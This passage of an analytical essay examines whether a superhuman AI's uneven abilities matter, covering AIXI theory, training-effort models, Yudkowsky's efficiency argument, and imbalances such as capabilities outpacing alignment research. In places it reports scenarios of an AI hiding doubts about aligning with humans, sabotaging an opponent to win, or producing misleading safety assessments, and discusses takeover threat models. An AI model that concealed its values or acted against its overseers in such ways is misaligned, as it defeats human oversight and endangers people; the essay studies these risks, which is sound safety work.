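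A better argument for lasting unevenness comes from what LeCun says about people. If human abilities are uneven, an AI whose abilities were level would still have unequal leads over us. Suppose some impartial scale puts humans at 20 for chess and 150 for recognising faces, and an AI scores 200 at both. Its leads are 180 and 50. To have equal leads, it would need to be worse at chess than at recognising faces by the same margin as we are, and nothing in its history would cause that.

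The argument needs only the premise that human strengths come from a history of survival that the AI doesn't share. It doesn't need an impartial scale, whose existence Chilson and Schwitzgebel would deny. Training on human writing and behaviour weakens the premise about survival, since an AI that learns from people may pick up some of their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. There is less reason to expect a system to keep that pattern if it goes far beyond its human examples. It would then be a coincidence if the AI led humans by the same amount in every domain. But the argument doesn't quantify how unequal the leads must be, and in some domains the best possible performance may be only a little above ours.

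### The best possible agent on average

Theorists have also described an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which is useful here because a shortage of resources cannot explain any unevenness it has. The theory starts from the Legg–Hutter score, on which Genewein and colleagues base their terms. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as follows. An agent acts in an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. The environment could be a game, a puzzle or any other situation that a computer program can describe, and the rewards define the goal. The agent's score is

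Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment and the sum runs over all computable environments. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. *K* is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

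Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because it earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. They point out that a simple program that keeps a table of what has worked before would outscore it. They also suspect that people might not score especially well, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the senses.

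The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* in general. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the upper end of a scale that real systems can only approach.

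AIXI is the best agent on average, but an agent can be best on average and still have uneven abilities. Suppose there are only two environments, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and a designer can build either of two agents.

| | Environment 1 (weight 0.7) | Environment 2 (weight 0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Agent Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Human | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

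P has the higher average, so it is the more intelligent agent by this measure, even though Q scores three times as high in the second environment. Both are superhuman in both environments. The example shows that the agent with the highest average can have an uneven profile, but not that it must. If the designer could also build an agent that scored 0.8 in both environments, that agent would have the highest average and an even profile.

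Genewein and colleagues confirm that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. A more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to do better only when the set is broad enough. For example, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because Google's self-driving system starts with knowledge about roads that AIXI would have to learn.

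The weights allow much more unevenness. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Two agents could therefore have nearly identical scores and completely different abilities in most environments, probably including the complicated ones that people live in.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can keep a weakness indefinitely rather than correcting it with experience, although Legg and Hutter say that it converges on optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so. Leike and Hutter construct a version of AIXI that starts out assuming that any departure from a fixed routine will very likely lead to zero reward forever. As long as the routine earns enough reward, the agent never tries anything else and so never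 discovers that the assumption is false. One such agent, whose task is to predict a sequence of bits, sticks to a routine that gets only a third of them right, whereas random guessing would get about half.

Extra exploration can relieve this problem, but the method discussed requires the agent to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Similarly, a real self-improving AI could leave an ability weak because it thought testing that ability was too risky.

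Leike and Hutter's main result is that the score depends on the choice of reference machine, meaning the language in which programs are written. That choice determines how long each program is, and therefore how much weight each environment gets. They describe a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action decides everything. An agent that takes the right action gets full reward for ever and scores above 0.999, while any other agent scores below 0.001. With similar machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is entirely subjective. They regard these reference machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice.

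Another theorem in the same paper does prove that some unevenness is permanent. For any two agents that behave differently, there is a situation in which they would choose different actions. Some environment leads to exactly that situation, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second none. So no agent can do at least as well as another in all computable environments and better in some. For example, in an environment that rewards doing nothing, even AIXI does worse than an agent that does nothing.

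Therefore, no AI can be superior in literally every environment, and "every domain" has to mean every domain on some list. The proof relies on an environment designed around the winner's behaviour, and ordinary tasks are seldom like that. An exception might be writing a letter exactly as a particular person would have written it, because that person sets the standard and the AI can at best equal it.

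### Where training puts its effort

Real systems get their abilities from training, where unevenness has more practical causes. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* treats training as a finite budget of small adjustments to a model. Each step makes the change that best serves the training objective, and each ability's share of that step depends on how much the change also improves it. The paper defines jaggedness as the variance of the total gains across abilities, so a model that improves equally at everything has a jaggedness of zero.

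*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* assumes that abilities change smoothly as the model's parameters change, that no training step harms any of the abilities under study, and that each ability's gain is roughly proportional to its share of the training effort. It uses these assumptions to derive a lower limit on jaggedness that rises as the effort becomes more concentrated.

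The proof has a gap, because its assumptions allow uneven effort to produce equal gains. Suppose early training spends one unit of effort on coding and gains two points, while later training spends two units on planning, at half the return per unit, and also gains two points. The conclusion does hold if training favours the same abilities throughout, which seems a fair description of training with one fixed objective.

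A second theorem shows that, with a fixed budget, more effort on one ability lowers the gain that the theory can guarantee for the others. The paper notes an exception where abilities share foundations, so that effort on one also improves another. It also shows how an objective can leave an ability underdeveloped. If the part of the objective that rewards long-term planning has a weight of 1%, and nothing else in training helps planning, each step improves planning only about a hundredth as much as it would at full weight.

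The theorems are about gains, not levels relative to humans, and a model that began with uneven abilities could become more even through uneven gains. The units are also a matter of choice, as the paper recognises, so the problem of a common scale arises here too. The paper proposes remedies, such as adding objectives for neglected abilities or penalising concentrated effort. Unevenness that developers can remove by changing the objective isn't permanent in the way that Leike and Hutter's is.

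Which abilities get the effort depends partly on how easily a computer can check success. A system may attempt a problem millions of times and learn from every result if the checking is automatic. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that systems with well-defined objectives can pass human performance through self-play or large-scale simulation, without imitating people. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list fit this pattern. They include proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, all of which a computer can test in some way. The list may exaggerate the pattern, because results that a computer can verify are also the easiest to announce with confidence.

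This cause could become stronger above human level. A proof checker works equally well on a student's exercise and on a proof that no mathematician could have found, but a person can judge between two long-term plans only if they understand the difference. Training that relies on human judgements may therefore stall not far above the judges' level, while training on proofs continues. Developers could follow the theory of uneven effort and give planning its own training objective, but they would first need a way to tell which of two superhuman plans is better.

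## The view that unevenness above human level makes no difference to humans

An AI might stay uneven for ever and still have no ability that people could call weak. On this view, people could not see the differences between its abilities and would not be affected by them. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick describes a popular version by Tomas Pueyo, who expects AI to improve until its jaggedness hardly matters, because human ability is mostly fixed. For example, an AI may always be bad at running a vending machine compared with its other skills, but still run one better than anybody else. Mollick replies that AI may never fully overlap with the range of human tasks, which is a doubt about whether an AI superhuman in every domain will ever exist. Yudkowsky has a more careful version of the argument, which assumes that it will.

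### Efficiency relative to humans

Yudkowsky's version of this view depends on efficiency, which means that human advice cannot improve the AI's choices. More exactly, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. Epistemic efficiency concerns the agent's beliefs, and instrumental efficiency concerns its actions.

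An epistemically efficient agent can make large errors, but you can't predict their direction. Even a superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun (roughly 10⁵⁷), and its estimate could be 10% out, but you couldn't predict that it would be 10% too low. Any reason you have to expect an undercount, such as the lightness of hydrogen atoms, is also available to the AI, which can correct for it.

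The stock market has something like this property over short periods. The share prices of big companies are often wrong and sometimes fall sharply, but anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% moves a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken. People who spot an error can get rich by trading on it, and their trades remove it. There are exceptions, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mention one in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by investing in Bank of America, but they point out that he was out-predicting the market on one company among a huge number.

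An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy gets it at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy you can think of. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow a plan that yields a million paperclips, and you can think of one that yields two million. In symbols, where *U* is the agent's measure of success, *π*₀ is the plan in the prediction and *π*₁ is yours,

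E[*U* | *π*₀] < E[*U* | *π*₁]

and this is a good reason to reject the prediction. It isn't a reason to expect *π*₁, because the AI may have found something better still. If the AI does follow *π*₀, the likeliest explanation is that you misjudged one of the two plans.

Nobody has yet seen an agent like this outside very narrow domains. Markets set prices but don't choose strategies, so no one can pay a market to design a better nuclear plant than any human could. Companies do choose strategies, but Arbital notes that a company's shares often rise as soon as it drops a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. Chess programs come closer. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a 1985 program, which might have a visible habit such as moving its queen too much, with a 2015 program, whose moves an amateur can explain only by supposing that they lead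 to a win.

Unevenness might then stop mattering to people. A chess beginner can't find the mistakes of a club champion or a world champion, although the world champion is far stronger. Likewise, if system C were efficient at both persuasion and proof-writing, people would find no errors in either, even if it were much closer to perfection in one of them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on weaknesses

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss missing abilities more than unequal ones. They answer "No" to the question *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* They call it "Hollywood logic" to suppose that a superintelligence must have a flaw such as a lack of creativity or an inability to understand love, and they say that real AIs have nothing analogous. This is plausible for flaws of that kind, but KataGo's defeats show that real AIs can have other exploitable flaws.

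Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest example, the chess computer Deep Blue, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, believed it couldn't work out the long-term consequences of a pawn structure. In their 1996 match he avoided giving it any concrete target to calculate towards, and he won. A year later he lost to an improved Deep Blue. Yudkowsky and Soares say he was right in one sense about what the program lacked, since it evaluated positions by fairly simple rules. It made up for this by calculating much further ahead, and so found moves that Kasparov had thought required intuition.

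The example shows that a strong ability can compensate for a weak one, but that the weakness still hurt performance. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that today's best chess programs combine search with neural networks that evaluate positions at a glance, and that the programs play worse without those networks.

*Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* is less certain about the gaps in current AI, saying that unreliability could hold AI back for years or could be the last obstacle before it crosses a critical threshold. None of this settles the case of an AI like C, which has every ability humans have but is much further ahead of them in some domains than in others. Reaching a conclusion about C from efficiency requires a further argument.

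### The argument as a series of premises

1. The AI is superhuman in every domain.
2. An AI that is superhuman in a domain is also efficient there, relative to humans.
3. If the AI is efficient in every domain, humans cannot find a better move than the one it makes, even with help.
4. If humans cannot find a better move, they can neither exploit the AI's weaker abilities nor rely on them as limits.
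5. If humans can do neither, the unevenness of the AI's abilities has no effect on what happens to them.

The conclusion follows if all five are true. The first is the hypothesis under discussion, and each of the others is open to doubt.

### From superhuman to efficient

Arbital's ladder of relative ability allows for an AI that is superhuman without being efficient. Yudkowsky encountered such a case in March 2016, when AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. When AlphaGo was about to win the third game, Yudkowsky (2016) used it to illustrate instrumental efficiency in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*. Professionals had thought they could see AlphaGo making mistakes, which he compared to thinking you can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

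AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated the post, and concluded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to understand but a few really were stupid. He used "Kasparov Window" for the stage when a program is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to beat it, and conceded that this stage might last longer than he had thought. KataGo was still at this stage in 2022.

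Yudkowsky replied that chess programs had left this stage years before, so even the smartest human could no longer see a flaw in their play. Arbital calls the programs efficient only relative to ordinary players, since a grandmaster with hours to think might find a better move. Yudkowsky also replied that superhuman AI with bugs would appear only where AI did little or nothing to improve itself. If so, the second premise depends on AI repairing itself, which is difficult because it must find and measure its own weaknesses.

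One reader of Arbital's article tried to prove the premise. The proof assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting the errors in its own estimates. It concludes that humans can't predict any of the AI's errors, because the AI could predict any error that humans could and would already have corrected it.

The proof works only if "better" means better in every case. An AI could be far better than humans at finding its own errors and still miss a few that they can find, just as a weaker chess player can sometimes spot a move that a stronger program has missed. To rule this out, one must assume that the AI finds every error any human can find, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

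Efficiency is also least likely where the AI's lead is smallest. C is barely ahead at persuasion, so a good barrister might quite often see a better argument than the one it chose, even if no mathematician could improve on its proofs. Efficiency would be much more believable if all of C's scores were far higher, however uneven they remained. The argument therefore works only if even the AI's weakest abilities are far above human level, which may not be true of an AI that has only just become superhuman in its last few domains.

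### Humans with tools and with other AIs

Efficiency is always relative to someone, and "humans" is a vague standard because it doesn't specify what tools people can use. Arbital says that people cannot detect the 2015 chess program's flaws "without machine assistance". With a stronger program on a laptop, an amateur could find some of them in seconds. Genewein and colleagues' definition limits the human experts to the technology of 2010, but people dealing with a superintelligence would use whatever technology they had.

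Humans might have other AIs to help them. System B scores 145 at persuasion, 40 points more than C, and could presumably see mistakes in C's arguments that no unaided person would notice. C's unevenness would then matter a great deal, because its weakest ability would be the obvious place for B to look for mistakes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises the general point in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses a scenario in which AI kills everyone. The scenario assumes technology far beyond today's within a few years, and Buterin asks what happens if both sides have it.

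A defender could answer that B might not be on our side, or that C might reach this level long before any rival. Either is possible, but neither follows from C being efficient relative to humans. The defender could also require C to be efficient relative to people together with all their tools and all other AIs. That would make the third premise true by definition but the second much harder to believe, since beating every human in a domain is no evidence of beating every other machine.

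### Good moves from a bad position

An agent can make the best moves available and still lose. If Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has only a king against a king and queen, anyone who has learned the standard method will checkmate it. The position is lost whatever Stockfish plays, so the person never finds a better move for it than the one it makes.

Outside chess, a good position might mean control of the electricity supply, greater numbers, or possession of something the other side needs. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge one such advantage when they write that Stockfish beats a human whatever the human does, "short of turning Stockfish off". They would expect a superintelligence to see that coming, which Stockfish can't do, but it might still be unable to prevent it. Arbital says only that a strongly superhuman AI "may" win from a much worse starting position. A review of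 the book in Lawfare treats it as an open question whether an AI with goals opposed to ours would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

How bad a position an AI can overcome depends on the size of its lead, which counts against the fourth premise. A chess master might find no errors in either of two programs, yet only one of them might be able to beat the master after giving up a knight at the start. Similarly, an AI that is only slightly better than any human at persuasion might fail to win over a guard who has orders not to talk. The guard's employers would then benefit from the AI's weaker ability without having found a mistake in it.

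### Exploiting a weakness, relying on it and being affected by it

The claim that unevenness "makes no difference" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that humans cannot exploit the AI's weakest ability. Efficiency supports this claim to the extent that exploiting an ability means finding its mistakes. The support also depends on humans having no better AI to help them and no great advantage of position.

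Another claim is that humans cannot rely on the AI's weak ability to limit what it will do. This warning is reasonable even for an AI that is not efficient everywhere, because an agent blocked in one domain may reach the same result through another. Deep Blue, for example, used search in place of judgement. Arbital points out that a superintelligence could not beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe on paper, but that in a real game it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the player. The fact that competent play leads to a draw therefore does not guarantee one. Humans can safely rely on such a limit only if it holds for every way the AI could reach the result.

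The remaining claim is that the relative strengths of the AI's abilities don't affect what happens to people. This can be false even when the other two claims are true. For example, two medical AIs might both want to help, and both be efficient in every domain relative to humans with all their tools. The first is vastly better than people at discovering drugs and somewhat better at surgery, while the second is vastly better at surgery and somewhat better at discovering drugs. No one can find a mistake in either AI's treatment, and no one could safely plan on its weaker skill staying weak. But a patient with an inoperable tumour that would respond to an undiscovered drug might survive if treated by the first AI but not the second.

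A defender might say that the argument was always about hostile AIs. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person playing Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. If humans would be defeated by a superhuman AI with any profile of abilities, the differences between profiles affect only how the defeat happens. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from efficiency alone. It also requires that the AI's goals be bad for us whatever its strengths are, that every possible profile be enough to achieve those goals, and that people not care how long the defeat takes or what happens along the way.

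A commenter on Arbital's article made a related objection, that the safety problem does not seem to change in kind when an AI becomes "smarter in every way" than humans. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. If the commenter is right, nothing special happens when an AI's last ability passes ours. Suppose an AI is slightly worse than people at persuasion, and its effect on the world depends heavily on whether it is better at biology or at hacking. Making it slightly better than people at persuasion would hardly end that dependence.

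## The view that the balance among superhuman abilities still shapes outcomes

Making one ability stronger often creates more work for another. Suppose people invent ten dangerous technologies a year and work out how to use eight of them safely. An AI then takes over both jobs, inventing 1,000 a year and working out how to use 100 of them safely. It is a hundred times better than people at inventing and more than twelve times better at making inventions safe. Yet the number of new technologies that nobody knows how to use safely rises from two a year to 900.

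On this view, the balance among an AI's abilities still affects people even when none of those abilities is below human level. The example measures both abilities in technologies per year, so it doesn't need a common scale for all abilities. Wherever one ability creates tasks for another, we can ask whether the second keeps up.

An AI might invent only 100 technologies a year if it knew the limits of its own judgement and no competitor was pushing it to go faster. But its weaker ability would then limit its output, and people would get a tenth of the inventions they could have had.

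### Inventing technology and judging whether to use it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that AI will become good at science faster than it becomes wise. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, covers whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that reducing some risks other than an AI takeover to an acceptable level would probably require a pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. For example, treating AIs well may depend on understanding consciousness, and an AI could design a billion digital minds before anyone knew whether they could suffer.

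Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a period in which AI research drives a century of technological progress in a few years. People would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, on issues such as new weapons of mass destruction and digital beings that deserve moral consideration.

Judgement might lag behind other abilities because philosophy gives so little feedback. Designers can see when an engine doesn't work, but a mistake about ethics can go unnoticed for centuries. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, observed that bad philosophical ideas can survive for ever, whereas bad scientific ideas can die out because supporters of better ones keep gathering evidence until their opponents give in.

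Dai suggests another cause in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Training might make an AI certain that it should align with humans, and the AI might then suppress philosophical reasoning that raised doubts about this. Or it might accept uncertainty about ethics in general but avoid applying it to its own values, which would distort its thinking about what AIs should value. In both cases, the training that made the AI safer would also make it worse at judging philosophical questions. The AI might also come to doubt that it should align with humans and hide the doubt.

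The best objection is that the AI is, by hypothesis, a better judge than any human, so people would do better to rely on its judgement than on their own on any given question. That is true, but the questions would also be harder than any people have faced, and would come up more often. Carlsmith (2026) says in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. It may also be hard to confirm that the AI is the better judge. Another Forethought interview discusses whether we could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since we have trouble evaluating philosophy beyond our own level. People might believe that the AI had no sub-human abilities left when it still did.

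### Persuading people and being right

An AI could be more accurate than a human expert and still leave people with more false beliefs. In this invented example, each makes 100 claims to the same audience.

| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| True claims made | 80 | 85 |
| False claims made | 20 | 15 |
| Share of true claims the audience accepts | 60% | 95% |
| Share of false claims the audience accepts | 20% | 95% |
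| True claims accepted | 48 | about 81 |
| False claims accepted | 4 | about 14 |

The audience catches most of the expert's mistakes, but the AI is so persuasive that the audience accepts its mistakes as readily as its true claims. False claims make up about 8% of what the audience accepts from the expert and 15% of what it accepts from the AI. The audience also gains 33 true beliefs, so whether it is worse off depends on how much harm the errors do. If the AI were just as persuasive but right 98 times out of 100, the audience would accept only about two false claims, fewer than it accepts from the expert.

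Dai counts AI-powered persuasion among the risks that may take a long pause to address. Defending against it may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it reliable. To resist a bad argument about values, people need some way to tell that it is bad, and they can't test it the way they can test a claim about a bridge.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can separate good advice from persuasive advice. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) contrasts two ways of training a medical AI. One rewards the AI whenever its patients recover, so it gains by talking them into the treatment it favours. The other rewards it for describing what would follow from each choice, so it gains nothing by persuading them. An AI trained the second way could present several options with their likely costs,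 benefits and risks.

I find this convincing as a point about what is possible, but Drexler accepts that competition may favour AI systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons. A company whose AI adviser tells customers what they want to hear may outsell one whose adviser is frank. The danger is also smaller if AI systems can't become much more persuasive than the best humans.

### Attacking and defending

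An attacker needs only one way into a computer system, so the defender has to close them all. Suppose a program has 1,000 security flaws and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding each remaining flaw. A defender who fixes 990 leaves the attacker about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the other ten, while a defender who fixes 999 leaves a 10% chance. The two defenders differ by only nine flaws in a thousand, and both might be far better than any human team.

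An AI might be equally good at designing viruses and vaccines, but a virus can spread by itself, while a vaccine protects nobody until a factory makes it and people agree to take it. Early defences avoid some of this delay. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes AI screening to stop malicious people from synthesising viruses that could cause a pandemic, and AI surveillance to detect a threatening virus early enough to contain it.

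The best objection is that attack and defence often use the same skill, at least in computing. The Linux flaws that AI has discovered could have helped whoever learned of them first. A defender can search its own code for flaws before releasing it. With enough skill, it might prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Attackers who rely on such flaws would then fail, however good they were.

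This objection is strong for new software that its owners keep up to date. It is weaker for old hospital machines, and weaker still for the human body, which nobody can redesign before an attack. It also implies that who gets the AI first and how fast repairs spread matter at least as much as the AI's own balance of skills.

### Advancing AI and keeping it aligned

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while capabilities researchers try to make the systems more powerful. Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to build the next generation of AI and would learn how to align it over the same ten years. An AI then speeds up capabilities research a hundredfold and alignment research tenfold, so it is superhuman at both. It builds the next generation in about five weeks but needs a year to learn how to align it. For almost eleven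 months, the developer has a system it could switch on but doesn't know how to align.

Another commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives two reasons to expect such an imbalance. Researchers can ultimately measure capabilities by something objective, such as revenue or the world's production of chips, but they must rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but may not get another chance after a failure of alignment. Carlsmith basically agrees, and says that restraint in developing capabilities would be important even if AI could do alignment research.

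*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, adds that some alignment results may be unsafe to verify. For instance, the most direct way to find out whether an AI would seize power is to give it the chance.

The imbalance may affect only part of alignment research. Carlsmith distinguishes research that people can judge by experiments or by whether a number goes up from "conceptual" research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. Einstein's theory of relativity wasn't conceptual by this definition, because physicists could test its predictions. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that an AI needs much the same abilities to run alignment experiments as to run capabilities experiments, so AI should become able to do both at about the same time. He expects AI to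 have more difficulty deciding what the experiments should measure, which is closer to conceptual work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general lag. In its experiment, AI agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve the model's safety scores without making it less capable. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and the best AI methods did better than theirs. Starting from the humans' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. The AI methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

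But all ten failures already had tests that produced a score. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't check whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) places the danger in open-ended research, where AIs could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment without meaning to deceive anyone. If developers train these AIs to satisfy reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one AI may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand copies may provide little more evidence than one copy's conclusion.

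Commercial pressure might help, because a company that wants an AI biologist needs an AI that can question what an experiment measures. One of the essay's readers had found two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about one millisecond and about ten, and believed that one of the experiments had measured the wrong thing. Repeating both experiments wouldn't reveal such a mistake. Carlsmith expects this pressure to help with alignment work that resembles ordinary science. He is less hopeful about work that resembles philosophy, where people have a worse record of telling good answers from bad.

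### Changing the order in which abilities arrive

If a dangerous ability would arrive before the one that protects people from it, one response is to try to reverse the order. Nielsen (2024) describes "differential technological development" as the idea that humanity should slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up those that make it safer. He traces the term, though not the idea, to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

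Forethought applies the idea to AI. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive in 12 months and the defence against it in 14. Speeding up the defence by three months would put it first, and when AI is advancing fast, even a month can make a large difference in ability. Forethought expects people could speed up some applications by only weeks or months, and others by years. They could collect training data, devise ways to grade performance, persuade companies to provide computing power, or prepare institutions to adopt a tool as soon as it works. A group can usually do these things alone, whereas delaying a dangerous ability may require everyone's agreement.

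The candidates include tools for forecasting, negotiation and information security, as well as AI that does safety research. Some could backfire. A tool that helps groups coordinate could help a small clique seize power, and a tool for making binding commitments could make threats more credible. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* also favours relatively short-term efforts, because the near future is easier to predict and AI methods are less likely to change in the meantime.

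Cotton-Barratt's distinction affects which AI abilities are worth speeding up. He doesn't think making AI better at running alignment experiments is a priority, since progress in capabilities should bring that anyway. Making AI better at conceptual research would do more to change the balance, and he thinks it is probably worthwhile, although it could also contribute to dangerous technologies. Developers could track abilities over time to see whether the balance is changing. Morris and colleagues suggest that a marked divergence in a model's relative abilities may be an early sign of safety problems.

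### Toner on the order and intensity of abilities

*Taking Jaggedness Seriously* is the transcript of an October 2025 talk on uneven AI by Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She accepts that AI may eventually be better than humans at most or all things, but she objects to following a trend to its end point and ignoring what happens on the way. She compares the transition to a box of fluid with a hot plate at the bottom and a cold one at the top. She says the temperatures eventually even out, but for a long time the box is full of hot and cold swirls, which would affect a molecule inside far more than the average temperature would.

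Toner therefore asks in what order abilities will arrive, how far apart, and how intensely people will be able to use each one. Some abilities may be easy to scale up 100,000-fold, while others remain hard to use even once.

Her point about intensity carries over best to an AI with no sub-human abilities. A system could be better than anyone at both proofs and diplomacy, yet be able to attempt a million proofs overnight while having to wait for a foreign government to reply. Some of the causes she lists would also remain. Success would still be easier to check in mathematics than in business strategy, and a military AI would still face enemies trying to make it fail.

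The order in which abilities passed human level still matters once all of them are superhuman because, as Toner says, it affects who has power and who feels threatened, and therefore how people develop AI next. The order in which abilities pass later thresholds also matters. For example, an AI that had for years been better than humans at both breaking into computers and securing them might become able to break into almost any computer a year before it could secure them all.

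Other points depend on AI being worse than humans at some tasks. Toner expects teams of humans and AIs to remain useful for quite a long time because people can make up for what AI does badly. She gives the example of a colleague who manages grants through several awkward university computer systems and knows whom to call when the instructions are out of date. If an AI were superhuman in every domain, including this kind of work, people could help only with narrow weaknesses within a domain, like KataGo's.

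In the written version of the talk, Toner adds that people should work as hard as they can now on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and on AI that does safety research. If AI progressed evenly, it might make sense to wait for better AI before making a big effort on these. With uneven progress, they could be among the last abilities to improve. This advice is most useful while AI is still worse than humans at some things. After that, people could still direct more of a superhuman AI's effort towards defence, but a dangerous ability might have arrived before the defences were ready.

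### The profile as a design choice

Drexler's report suggests that people could choose much of a superintelligence's mix of abilities. He argues that specialised systems could together provide services at a superintelligent level without a single all-purpose agent. One system might translate languages, another might design aircraft, and others would develop new services on request. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services".

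The proposal relies on the difference between being able to learn something and having learned it. Like LeCun's group, Drexler thinks limited resources prevent any system from mastering everything, even if it could learn any one thing. Training a system hard for one task also tends to concentrate its abilities on that task. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. A system that designed aircraft would not need to do AI research.

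Under this arrangement, C's 165-point spread would partly reflect what its developers chose to build. They could put a lot of effort into checking facts and very little into persuasion. They could also have systems from separate projects check each other's work.

A cautious developer can choose which abilities to develop in its own systems, but not in those of its rivals. Drexler warns that AI services could help malicious people or produce addictive products. Abilities may also be hard to separate. Today's leading models are general-purpose, and a model that learns to explain an idea clearly probably also learns something about persuasion.

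### What unevenness means for human work

The balance among an AI's abilities also affects the value of human work, through comparative advantage. Suppose that in one day a person can write one proof or one review of someone else's work, while an AI can write 100 proofs or five reviews. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 20 proofs for each review it writes, while the person gives up only one.

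Suppose a laboratory needs five reviews a day. Alone, the AI spends the whole day on them and writes no proofs. If a person writes one review, the AI finishes the other four in four-fifths of the day and uses the rest to write 20 proofs. The person could have written only one proof that day, so reviewing instead makes their day 20 times as valuable.

If the AI were 100 times better at both tasks, dividing the work this way would gain nothing, because the AI would give up one proof for each review, just as the person does. A day of human work would add one proof whichever task the person did. The person's work is worth more in the first case because the AI's lead is uneven.

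This value lasts only while AI time is scarce. If a day of the AI's time costs $1,000, each of its reviews costs $200, and a person could charge nearly $200 for a day's work. If cheaper computing cuts the cost to $10 a day, the person has to compete with reviews that cost $2. They might earn nothing well before that, since explaining the task to them and checking the result could take the AI longer than writing the review.

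Comparative advantage does not make people safe or give them control. The calculation assumes that the AI, or whoever runs it, pays for human work, but a system powerful enough to take what it wanted might not. The land and electricity that keep a person alive could also be worth more to the AI than that person's reviews. Even a well-paid reviewer would have no say over what the AI did with its 20 extra proofs.

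## How unevenness above human level can be measured

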